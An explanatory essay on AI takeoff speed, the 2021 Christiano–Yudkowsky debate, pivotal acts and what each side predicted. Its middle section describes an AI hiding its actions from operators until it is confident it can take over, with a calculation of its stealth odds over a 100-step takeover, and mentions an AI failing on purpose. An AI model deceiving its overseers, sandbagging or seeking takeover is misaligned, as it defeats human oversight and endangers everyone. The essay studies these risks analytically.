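# Takeoff speed and the choice between decisive and incremental AI safety strategies

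## What takeoff speed, a pivotal act and gradual strengthening mean

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to power far beyond that of humans. Guesses about its length range from minutes to centuries. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe need some view on how long takeoff will last, because it affects what they should prepare for. One strategy relies on a single decisive action by the first developer whose AI is strong enough to carry it out. The other relies on many smaller steps that different people take over years, making the world steadily safer.

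Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an abrupt takeoff and thinks humanity will survive only if somebody performs a pivotal act. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment), expects weaker AI to transform the world before the most dangerous systems exist. Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that disagreements about takeoff speed underlie most policy disputes about AI risk, including whether governments should try to slow AI development.

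### Duration, continuity and lead

"Speed" mixes together how long the transition lasts, whether it is continuous, and how far the leading developer is ahead of the rest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the research group AI Impacts summarizes his categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff lasting from several months to a few years would leave time for some responses, but not for most institutions to work at their normal pace.

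AI progress is continuous if each system is only slightly more capable, or has only slightly more effect, than an earlier one. Matthew Barnett stresses in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) that continuous progress can still be very fast. His example is GANs, a family of image generators. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones, yet every paper along the way made minor improvements on the last and used somewhat more computing power.

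The lead is how far ahead the most advanced developer is of the next one, measured in time. It can be large even when progress is continuous. Barnett points out that rifles improved a little each decade, but countries that could afford to manufacture them still had a large advantage over those that couldn't.

A takeoff can be continuous and still be fast enough to give one company a large lead, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a company's AI does research on itself and produces a new version every day for two months, each 10 percent more productive than the one before. No version is a leap, so the takeoff is continuous, but after sixty days the newest version is about 300 times as productive as the first. A competitor on the same path stays within about 10 percent of the leader throughout if it is one day behind, but if it is six weeks behind, the leader's system ends up about 55 times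 as productive as its own.

A gradual takeoff can still be fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander compared it to the face of Everest, where no spot is much higher than the spots a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson expected significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Some countries take longer than this whole process to pass a law, but many people would call it a slow takeoff.

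The word "slow" has caused much confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to people using it to mean "smooth". It argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, since each generation of AI helps to build the next. One commenter observed that some people call a takeoff "slow" if it lasts more than six months, and others only if it lasts more than ten years.

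### Christiano's test and an objection to it

Christiano proposed a definition of takeoff speed that can be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Any other takeoff is fast, including a jump within days or weeks from a world that still looks ordinary.

Even a "slow" takeoff requires very fast growth. At 3 percent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, far above any rate the world economy has ever reached, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. So the question behind the test is whether the world goes through a period of very fast growth before growth becomes overwhelming. In a fast takeoff as Christiano describes it, growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without an intermediate period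 at 30 percent.

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are crude, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such case in recorded economic history.

Some views fit the test awkwardly. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed it in September 2021, Yudkowsky objected that he never expected growth of 3,000 percent. He expected growth to stay at around 5 percent until an AI killed everybody within seconds. This counts as fast under the test, but only because no four-year doubling would come first. Sceptics who think AI will merely sustain present growth, or add half a percentage point to it, expect no takeoff.

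A technology that develops gradually can also fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. While the AI part is small, it adds little to total growth. If AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and that part doubles in a year, it adds only about one percentage point. Most of the effect on output therefore comes late, when AI is already close to transforming everything.

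Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, has a more basic complaint that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He thinks strategy should focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and this may come before output accelerates. Growing AI capability causes both, but with different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies then have to design products, test them and build factories. Taking political power may require much less. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for automating offices but might still be well worth the price as a political faction's secret strategist.

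Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth accelerated only around 1850. He allows that the point of no return could instead come years after growth accelerates.

The parallel is loose, since nobody can say exactly what an AI takeover would correspond to in 1700, but the argument about separate delays does not depend on it. Christiano's test can still be used to label paths of economic growth, but it is a poor guide to how much warning people will get. A takeoff could pass the test and still give no clear sign of danger before people lose control, and one that fails it could follow years of visible trouble. Kokotajlo would rather ask directly about the conditions that matter, such as whether many projects are close to the most advanced,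 whether people in power take the risk seriously, and whether there are warning shots, which are visible AI failures that do limited harm and could prompt a correction.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that lastingly prevents other AI systems from destroying the world. The standard example comes from a written conversation in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment than he was. Yudkowsky supposed that, at best, only a few developers would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, for three months to two years. He thought somebody would have to use that period to stop the others from causing a disaster later. His example was to build self-replicating machines the size of molecules, release them into the air, and have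 them melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI.

He chose the example to show how much power such an act takes, and his reply to anyone appalled by it was "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." He thought machines operating in the open world would meet so many complications that making them safe would take more alignment work than necessary. He said he had an easier act in mind, also far outside what was politically acceptable, but did not name it. He used the example again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), with "burn" in place of "melt", and called it a mild overestimate of the power required.

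Alignment researchers keep the definition of a pivotal act narrow so that people can't call a favourite project pivotal by pointing to a chain of indirect benefits. An AI that proves theorems would advance mathematics, which may help with alignment, but it would be one contribution among many and would leave the danger much the same. The researchers compare the situation to dealing cards until an ace comes up, where red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is well worth having but isn't pivotal, whereas one that raises it from 10 to 90 percent is.

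An act can be pivotal by this standard without finishing the job. Suppose an AI copied fifty human researchers into software and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed. One week would give them about 190 years to work on alignment, and they might still fail. In most of the debate, though, people use a plainer meaning, an act that stops everyone else from building the AI that kills us. Such an act doesn't have to involve force, or even AI. A worldwide ban would qualify if it held, but Yudkowsky told Ngo that he knew of no sufficient act that humans could perform unaided.

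### Decisive strategic advantage and critical tries

An actor able to melt every GPU on Earth could probably do much else. Bostrom calls that position a decisive strategic advantage, a term that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces to *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. The holder might be a government, a company or an AI. A developer with this advantage could in principle perform a pivotal act without taking over the world.

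Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, splits the concept further for cases where AIs are the holders. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), he distinguishes an AI that could take over alone, a group of AIs that could do so by coordinating, and a group whose members could disempower humanity by each grabbing power without coordinating, over a short or long period. Carlsmith thinks the world may be able to avoid ever giving a single AI that position. Avoiding it with groups is harder, because the obvious defence against one powerful AI is to use several others.

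These distinctions affect what counts as a critical try, an attempt to build or use an AI in which failure cannot be reversed. For Yudkowsky, the first critical try comes when somebody operates an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Carlsmith ties it to the first moment at which AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage, because safety then depends on what they choose to do rather than on what they are able to do. He also cautions that "critical" describes how bad and how final a failure would be, not how likely it is. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to deadly poison, but nobody worries because the chance of poison is tiny.

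### Gradual strengthening

Gradual strengthening means lowering the risk through many separate improvements in alignment, defence and policy, none of them decisive alone. Examples include better tests for deception, more secure computer networks and a law requiring companies to report accidents. Its supporters sometimes compare AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with layers of protection so that one failure does not set off the next. Carlsmith describes a world that such work could aim for, in which power stays spread out and defences keep improving, so that no single AI would succeed if it tried to take over.

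The strategy relies heavily on iteration, which means repeatedly building a system, seeing it fail, finding the cause and correcting it. Barnett sketches how this might work if AI progress is continuous. Developers notice that some deployed systems are pursuing the wrong goals and shut them down, with the help of monitoring AIs that are only slightly weaker than the systems they watch. In his sketch, a failure resembles a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, more than a sudden conquest. Critics doubt that any number of such improvements would end the danger, which is why they invoke a pivotal act.

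### How speed can change the choice

Takeoff speed could favour one strategy over the other by at least three routes:

- It affects the size of the leader's advantage. Cotra's illustration is a lead of six months in AI. If AI advances so quickly that those months are worth centuries of progress in weapons technology, the leader can probably impose its will on everyone else. If they are worth a year or two of progress, it probably can't.
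- It limits the number of iterations before a critical try. If one round takes three months, a two-year takeoff has room for eight, and a two-month takeoff does not have room for one.
- It determines how much help weaker AI can give. Buck Shlegeris, who researches AI safety, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that in a slow takeoff many alignment problems appear early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a fast one the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote, and most of the alignment research has to come from people who were already worried.

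## The 2021 debate on whether AI progress would be continuous

All three routes depend on how fast takeoff is, which Christiano and Yudkowsky have debated at length. Christiano made his case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through it passage by passage in a chat channel. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued on and off until late November. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2021), published the logs almost unedited. They are sometimes bad-tempered, but they contain predictions that readers can now compare with five years of events.

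### Christiano's two premises and the crossover

*Takeoff Speeds* has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a system is easier to build, so somebody builds it first. The second is that this version has almost as large an effect. If both are true, very powerful AI will arrive before overwhelmingly powerful AI. Christiano expected AI that could make the economy grow by 50 percent a year to arrive some years before AI that could make it grow by 100 percent.

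Christiano gave an economic reason for the second premise. He argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because they would then have collected six months of enormous profits.

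Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but thinks it is nearly empty, because one can always find some precursor in hindsight. He rejects the second. In the first of the September logs, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he objects that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology often has far less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

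In 2021 Christiano added an argument about the crossover, the point at which AI contributes as much to AI research as humans do. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year, while AI contributes an eighth of a unit in the first year and twice as much each year after. The yearly total then runs 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5. AI makes little difference at first, and the curve steepens around the time its contribution matches that of humans.

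He described a starker version a week later, when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, in which AI replaces human researchers instead of working alongside them. While humans drive progress, AI output doubles about once a year. AI takes over the research when it can match that pace, and the next doublings take six months and then three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on would add up to 12 months, so all the later doublings would happen within a year of AI taking over the research.

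Christiano claimed that AI progress would accelerate from the speed of ordinary research, not that it would end gently. If an AI could double its capability in ten seconds, he argued, an earlier one could have done so in a year, and that earlier AI would already have overtaken humans.

Yudkowsky doubted that "the speed of AI progress" meant anything measurable. He asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be, and whether one slow human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, would prevent the doubling. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole field, including whatever bottlenecks it has. He allowed one large exception. He thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

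### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of the effect on the world. Natural selection changed relatively few genes to produce this difference. It shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but those brains could also build nuclear plants. He concludes that some small changes in design must bring very large gains in generality.

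Christiano had answered this in his essay. He argued that natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for being good at science or industry, and that a quantity can change abruptly when it isn't being optimized. Developers do try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it gave a reason why AI might develop differently from brains, but no reason to expect the particular smooth curve Christiano had in mind.

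The following week they argued about what separates human brains from others. Christiano thought it was mostly size, along with the modest changes that go with size. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans, he estimated that a chimpanzee would fall about four standard deviations below the average person, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky pointed to elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. He argued that if size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have evolved human-like intelligence before we did, so better algorithms must have come before the growth.

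Cotra pointed out that this was evidence of an advance somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require an advance between chimpanzees and humans in the same way. This weakens his example, because the chimpanzee comparison was supposed to show how much one late improvement can do. But it doesn't settle the matter in Christiano's favor. If a brain three times larger, of much the same design, is enough to get from termite-fishing to moon landings, then scaling up a similar design can also have abrupt effects.

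In November, Yudkowsky offered another version of the argument, which he and Christiano debated for most of an hour (Christiano and Yudkowsky 2021). He compared general intelligence to a substance that an animal needs in large amounts before it becomes useful. Humans could not outrun cheetahs until they had enough of it to build vehicles, and by then they dominated the planet. A shrewd investor in running speed would have funded muscles and tendons and ignored humans almost to the end. Investors in AI might likewise neglect the line of research that leads to the dangerous systems, because its early products make poor robots.

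Christiano thought the comparison with evolution left out the most important step. He was asking when AI could replace the people who design robots, not when it could make a better robot, and evolution has no equivalent because natural selection works without designers. He expected general AI to be mediocre before it was great, and the mediocre version to be extremely valuable for speeding up research. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could replace human designers, the world was about to end or already had. AI now does a growing share of the work at the leading AI companies and people still run them, so the evidence so far favors Christiano on this point.

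### Two thresholds

*Takeoff Speeds* holds that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky responded with the example of a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. He wrote that the pile's behaviour changes enormously between a factor of 0.999 and 1.001.

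A difference of 0.2 percent in the neutron multiplication factor does separate a reaction that dies out from one that explodes, but the two diverge slowly. A million neutrons become about 368,000 after 1,000 generations at a factor of 0.999, and about 2.7 million at 1.001, which is only about seven times as many. After 10,000 generations the numbers are 45 and 22 billion. At 1.001, each doubling takes 693 generations.

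In a nuclear pile, 1,000 generations of neutrons can pass in about a second, but 1,000 generations of AI would take 83 years if each took a month to build. At that pace, an AI that only just crossed the threshold of self-sustaining improvement would take off very slowly. An abrupt takeoff would need a multiplication factor well above one, or very short generations.

A pile also gives warning before it becomes critical. If neutrons keep arriving from an outside source, a pile with a factor *k* below one multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*), which is ten at 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and a thousand at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team tracked this rise while building the first pile in 1942 and predicted which layer would make it critical. In the analogy, human researchers are the outside source for AI. They should see AI multiply their output before it no longer needs them, unless a single new idea takes it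 from well below the threshold to well above it.

Whether that could happen is close to the centre of the disagreement. Yudkowsky uses the word "foom" for an AI improving itself at runaway speed. Christiano proposed asking how long each AI would need to foom, and guessed that this time halves each year. If so, an AI that needed two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needed two hours, so the slower AI would be the one that took off.

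Yudkowsky granted that the slower AI comes first, but not that it comes more than two years earlier. Cotra summarized his disagreement with Christiano in terms of the time to foom, which is infinite for a weak enough AI and at some point becomes finite. Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to a small number, while Christiano expects it to become a large number first and then shrink.

Yudkowsky's other threshold concerns what an AI decides to do. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions expects its operators to catch it, so it behaves well. One that is certain it can hide everything can act against them. Its behaviour therefore changes suddenly, even if its ability to hide meaning improves smoothly between those levels, perhaps within hours.

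A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a takeover takes 100 separate actions, and operators notice each one independently of the others. If the AI has a 95 percent chance of hiding each action, it has a 0.6 percent chance of hiding all 100. At 99 percent the chance is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. Most of the increase comes in the last few percentage points, where operators would have trouble measuring any difference in the AI's skill.

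Christiano's two premises don't rule this out. They concern how useful AI is, and an AI can be useful while it waits for the right time to act. He didn't answer the point directly in September 2021, but he later argued that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that this training selects strongly against systems that hold back. Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on alignment, replied that an AI could perform well in areas with plenty of training data and fail on purpose in others.

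The sudden change also depends on the AI judging its own stealth correctly. An overconfident AI would act too early, and its operators would get a warning shot.

### Regulation and economic growth

Christiano's test relies on precursors having a visible effect on world output, but Yudkowsky thought regulation would prevent this. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it, so designing one faster would change nothing. He also argued that a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless economically, although it could be very valuable in a new city built around such cars, if anyone were allowed to build one. In his view, cleverness is economically rewarded only when there is enough of it to get around the rules, as there was with Bitcoin.

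Christiano replied that explosive growth would start outside housing and medicine, with factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build these. Cotra added research, manufacturing and shipping logistics, which regulators mostly leave alone and consumers never see. Christiano guessed that developing and making hardware and software would account for 10 to 20 percent of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

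Yudkowsky conceded that if chip production quadrupled from 2.5 percent of world output, that would start to look like part of a foom, even though total output would rise by only about 10 percent.

Yudkowsky's point about regulation is sound for some industries, but it is mainly an argument against Christiano's use of growth figures as a measure. It explains why powerful precursors might not appear in those figures, but it is no reason to think they will be weak. It also makes Yudkowsky's view harder to test. Christiano said the main thing he learned from the first evening was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere and earn a lot of money with AI, even if they could come out of nowhere and end the world with it.

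### Prototypes in places where few people invest

Yudkowsky ended that first evening with the objection that probably matters most, which is that new technologies often start as odd prototypes at the edge of a big field, where few people have invested. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny part of all spending on travel, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of military research. Even if trillions of dollars go into AI, he argued, the system that ends the world could still come from a small project outside the mainstream.

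Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the example of the Wright brothers the following week. Cotra, answering on Christiano's behalf, argued that the first flight had almost no effect on travel, and that aircraft changed the world only after decades of heavy investment. She compared the first flight to AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. On her account, the small, surprising start has already happened, and the long period of improvement remains. Yudkowsky thinks the kind of AI that matters has not yet had its equivalent of the first flight.

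Christiano accepts that leaps happen, but he expects them in areas where few people are working. He used Go as a test case, and his revised estimate was less favorable to his view than his first. He initially put DeepMind's AlphaZero about five years ahead of the earlier trend. He then recalculated in Elo points, a measure of playing strength. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in roughly five. After some allowances, he settled on about ten years ahead. He attributed the leap to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind arrived.

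A second case came up in November with EfficientZero, a new algorithm that had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view outright, because he took the efficiency gain to be between tenfold and a hundredfold. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated it at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind then published a similar result. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and that Christiano had won the point, but added that believers in jumps should expect to lose most weeks and win rarely.

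During the debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that Christiano's view depends on world-changing AI coming from a mainstream line of research, with far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. Christiano said that even one big AI application from a clever idea in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge his view.

The strongest systems so far have come from large language models, which received most of the money, so the assumption has held up to now. But it is hard to test, because after any leap somebody can define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. A commenter on the log pointed out that flight was a fairly crowded field in 1903 if one counts balloons and airships, but powered aeroplanes were not.

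### How often technologies have leapt ahead

To find out how common leaps are, AI Impacts collected nearly forty technological trends, such as the size of ships, the span of bridges and the power of explosives, and looked for new records far above the earlier trend. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier rate of progress would have taken to cover it. By 2020 they had found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the steamship *Great Eastern* and a superconductor discovered in 1987. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps, but the researchers had looked for trends in which people suspected jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower.

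Christiano and his allies took the survey as support for their view. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the September discussion, said it shows that useful ideas are spread out enough that one discovery does not usually dominate. He already expected very rapid progress towards the end, as AI speeds up its own development. He thought that supposing someone also finds a secret algorithm with no weaker predecessors at that very moment adds a second unlikely event.

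Rob Bensinger of MIRI couldn't see how the survey's data on things like bridge lengths was relevant to AI. He argued that whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about computer science, and that the history of bridge lengths would be the same either way. Cotra answered that the survey measures how often a single new idea improves something far beyond the previous trend when people are working hard to improve it, and that this doesn't depend on AI resembling bridges.

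A base rate is most useful to someone who knows nothing about the particular technology, and Yudkowsky believes he knows something about intelligence. The survey also found ten century-sized jumps in about forty trends, which is not a tiny number, and they include nuclear weapons, the example people most often compare with AI. The survey is a reason to doubt a confident forecast of a leap, but a poor reason to put the chance near zero. In comments on the November log, Christiano himself put 30 percent on a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10 to 20 percent on something like Yudkowsky's version.

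### Kosoy's second curve

Kosoy has proposed a model in which progress is continuous but takeoff still catches people unprepared. It builds on two of Christiano's ideas. The first is that AI progress follows a hyperbola. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the level, *dx/dt* = *ax*², so the level *x* = 1/(*a*(*T* − *t*)) becomes infinite at the finite time *T*. The second is that a new technology starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it later, so the best available performance improves at a different rate after the crossing but doesn't jump.

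Both curves in Kosoy's model are hyperbolas. The first represents AI that helps research in ordinary ways, such as writing code, and the second represents AI designed specifically to improve itself.

A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the first curve is 20/(20 − *t*), with *t* in years. It starts at 1, reaches 2 in year 10 and becomes infinite in year 20. The second curve is 2/(11 − *t*), which starts at 0.18 and reaches 1 in year 9, when the first is at 1.8. The curves meet at 2 in year 10. The best available AI does not jump in capability at that moment, but its rate of improvement rises tenfold. Its curve now becomes infinite in year 11, nine years earlier than someone who had tracked only the best systems would have expected.

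Christiano generally responds to crossing curves by saying that people can see both of them. New technologies usually attract attention and money well before they overtake the old ones, as solar power and early cars did. That would help here if the second curve were public, but if a company kept such a system to itself for a year, everyone else would see only the first curve. Kosoy also has to assume that skill at self-improvement comes early compared with other abilities, whereas Christiano sees nothing special about that skill. Kosoy cites theoretical models in support, but no AI has yet followed a second curve of this kind.

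### What each side predicted

Christiano wanted to bet and offered to let Yudkowsky choose almost any quantity to bet on. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept describing people like him as surprised by events without predicting the next surprise. Yudkowsky replied that he knew little about the years before the end and would mostly extrapolate trends like anyone else. He offered one general prediction, that the time between AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking. Christiano also expected those times to be years rather than decades, so they had little to bet on.

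In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, an early AI model that wrote computer code. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that makes $320 million in 2026. Anthropic reported that its coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in $1 billion a year by late 2025 and $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, less than a year after it went on general sale. By then, that one product's income was almost eight times the $320 million.

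Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own. He said he would not be entitled to feel very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. He also said he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's path, a bet he would have won. If he had to choose an area for a big jump in income, he said, it would be a lightly regulated one like Codex. Christiano was right that coding assistants would start out poor and steadily improve, but he badly underestimated how fast income from them would grow.

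In 2021 Christiano estimated annual research spending at about $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and expected the total to reach trillions. Yudkowsky first said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A week later he said that spending above $50 billion on a single AGI project would start to be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that spending of $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps 20 to 1.

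The first marker has been reached, at least in spending commitments. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre programme on which they planned to spend $500 billion over four years. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft forecast combined capital spending of around $650 billion for the year, much of it for AI, after roughly $400 billion in 2025. This isn't research spending in the narrow sense, and it is still far from $10 trillion. But it has grown over several years, whereas Christiano had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the total rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

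Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, and said that if AI clearly caused it, he would take it as the beginning of Christiano's story coming true. He wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, which was sensible because world output grew by more than 6 percent in 2021 after shrinking the year before. It has since grown by about 3 percent a year. Christiano's prediction has no deadline, so it hasn't failed, and it could fail only if a catastrophe came first.

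Christiano predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI, and named the chip manufacturer TSMC for comparison. Yudkowsky made no counter-prediction. Nvidia's market value grew about ninefold, from about $550 billion in September 2021 to $5 trillion in October 2025, while TSMC's grew about two and a half times. Christiano's prediction was clearly wrong, and this bears on the debate because he had reasoned that competitors would quickly erode a lead in such a valuable market.

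Christiano did not expect AI to be able to carry out 2020-style machine-learning experiments without human input before a four-year doubling of world output. AI agents can now do many of these experiments, and there is no sign of such a doubling. He allowed that developments like this might come at the start of the four years, but for the prediction to hold on that basis, annual growth would soon have to rise from 3 percent to an average of about 19 percent.

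Christiano and Yudkowsky made one definite bet, on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) reports that Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, and that the AI had to exist before the contest.

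In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reached the same level. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. He had also given a less than 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and he was right about that, since both systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the last.

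Under Christiano's proposed scoring, the win counted as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, because his probability of 16 percent was twice Christiano's 8 percent. A loss would have counted against him by only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, or by somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

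That seems a large change given what the bet measured. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving before 2022, so even on his view a leap there was possible, and he wrote that the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. The result is better evidence that he underestimated the pace of AI progress, which can be fast and still continuous.

### Outcomes that both views allowed

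Much of what has happened since 2021 fits either view. Yudkowsky said he could imagine self-driving cars, a "super Codex" and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions within ten years, all before any AI with real generality. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in many industries. A boom in coding tools and chatbots is therefore weak evidence about which of them is right, even though it was more central to Christiano's model. Further growth in investment would not settle the matter either, since Yudkowsky said at the end of the first evening that the fatal prototype could appear alongside a trillion-dollar industry.

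Neither of them expected an AI to pass a demanding Turing test, in which a capable, practiced judge tries to tell it from a human, before the world had visibly changed. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Christiano had a harder test in mind, but this result came closer to passing it than either view would suggest while the world economy was still growing at 3 percent a year.

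The best evidence for distinguishing Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's would come from the last stretch, when AI begins to improve itself with little human help. Christiano expects people to watch this self-improvement speed up over a year or more. Yudkowsky sets no such minimum. He said there might or might not be a very strange period, of three months or two years, with half-genius systems around. He also wrote repeatedly that a slower run-up would still end with everyone dead.

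## Why a fast takeoff favours one decisive act

Near the start of his September 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained in a few paragraphs why he thinks somebody has to perform a pivotal act. Written out as four premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Some time after developers can build AGI, they will be able to build an AI that ends the world if somebody scales it up.
2. At best, only a few actors will have such an AI for a period of three months to two years. After that, too many will have it for all of them to be careful.
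3. Nothing that humans can do on their own will stop it from spreading.
4. No AI that is weak enough to be safe can stop it from spreading either.
5. So one of the early holders must use a powerful AI to stop everybody else.

The conclusion also requires that the early holder be able to stop the others, a premise Yudkowsky did not list separately. A head start of a few months must therefore give the holder enough power to overrule everyone else on Earth. Takeoff speed affects some of the other premises, but it matters most for this one.

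### Which premises depend on speed

Whether some AI could end the world does not depend on takeoff speed. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that one could. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future if somebody ran incredibly powerful unaligned AI on a server farm.

Takeoff speed affects what kind of world the AI would have to overpower. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that destroys the world when somebody turns it up. He would not have been surprised if the world ended before self-driving cars went on general sale. In that case, the dangerous AI would arrive in a world much like that of 2021. Christiano expects that by the time any AI can defeat humans with molecular machines, other AI systems will have either killed everyone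 in a more boring way or radically advanced human science. On his view, an AI that could easily defeat the world of 2021 might fail against the world in which it is built.

Yudkowsky used "turning it up" to mean running the same program for longer or on more chips. He pointed out that this worked with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which can search further ahead, but not with the language model GPT-3, and he expected it to work with the fatal system. It became possible with language models in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which can spend more computation on a hard question. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason in this way.

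The worry that dangerous AI will spread doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If all the large developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

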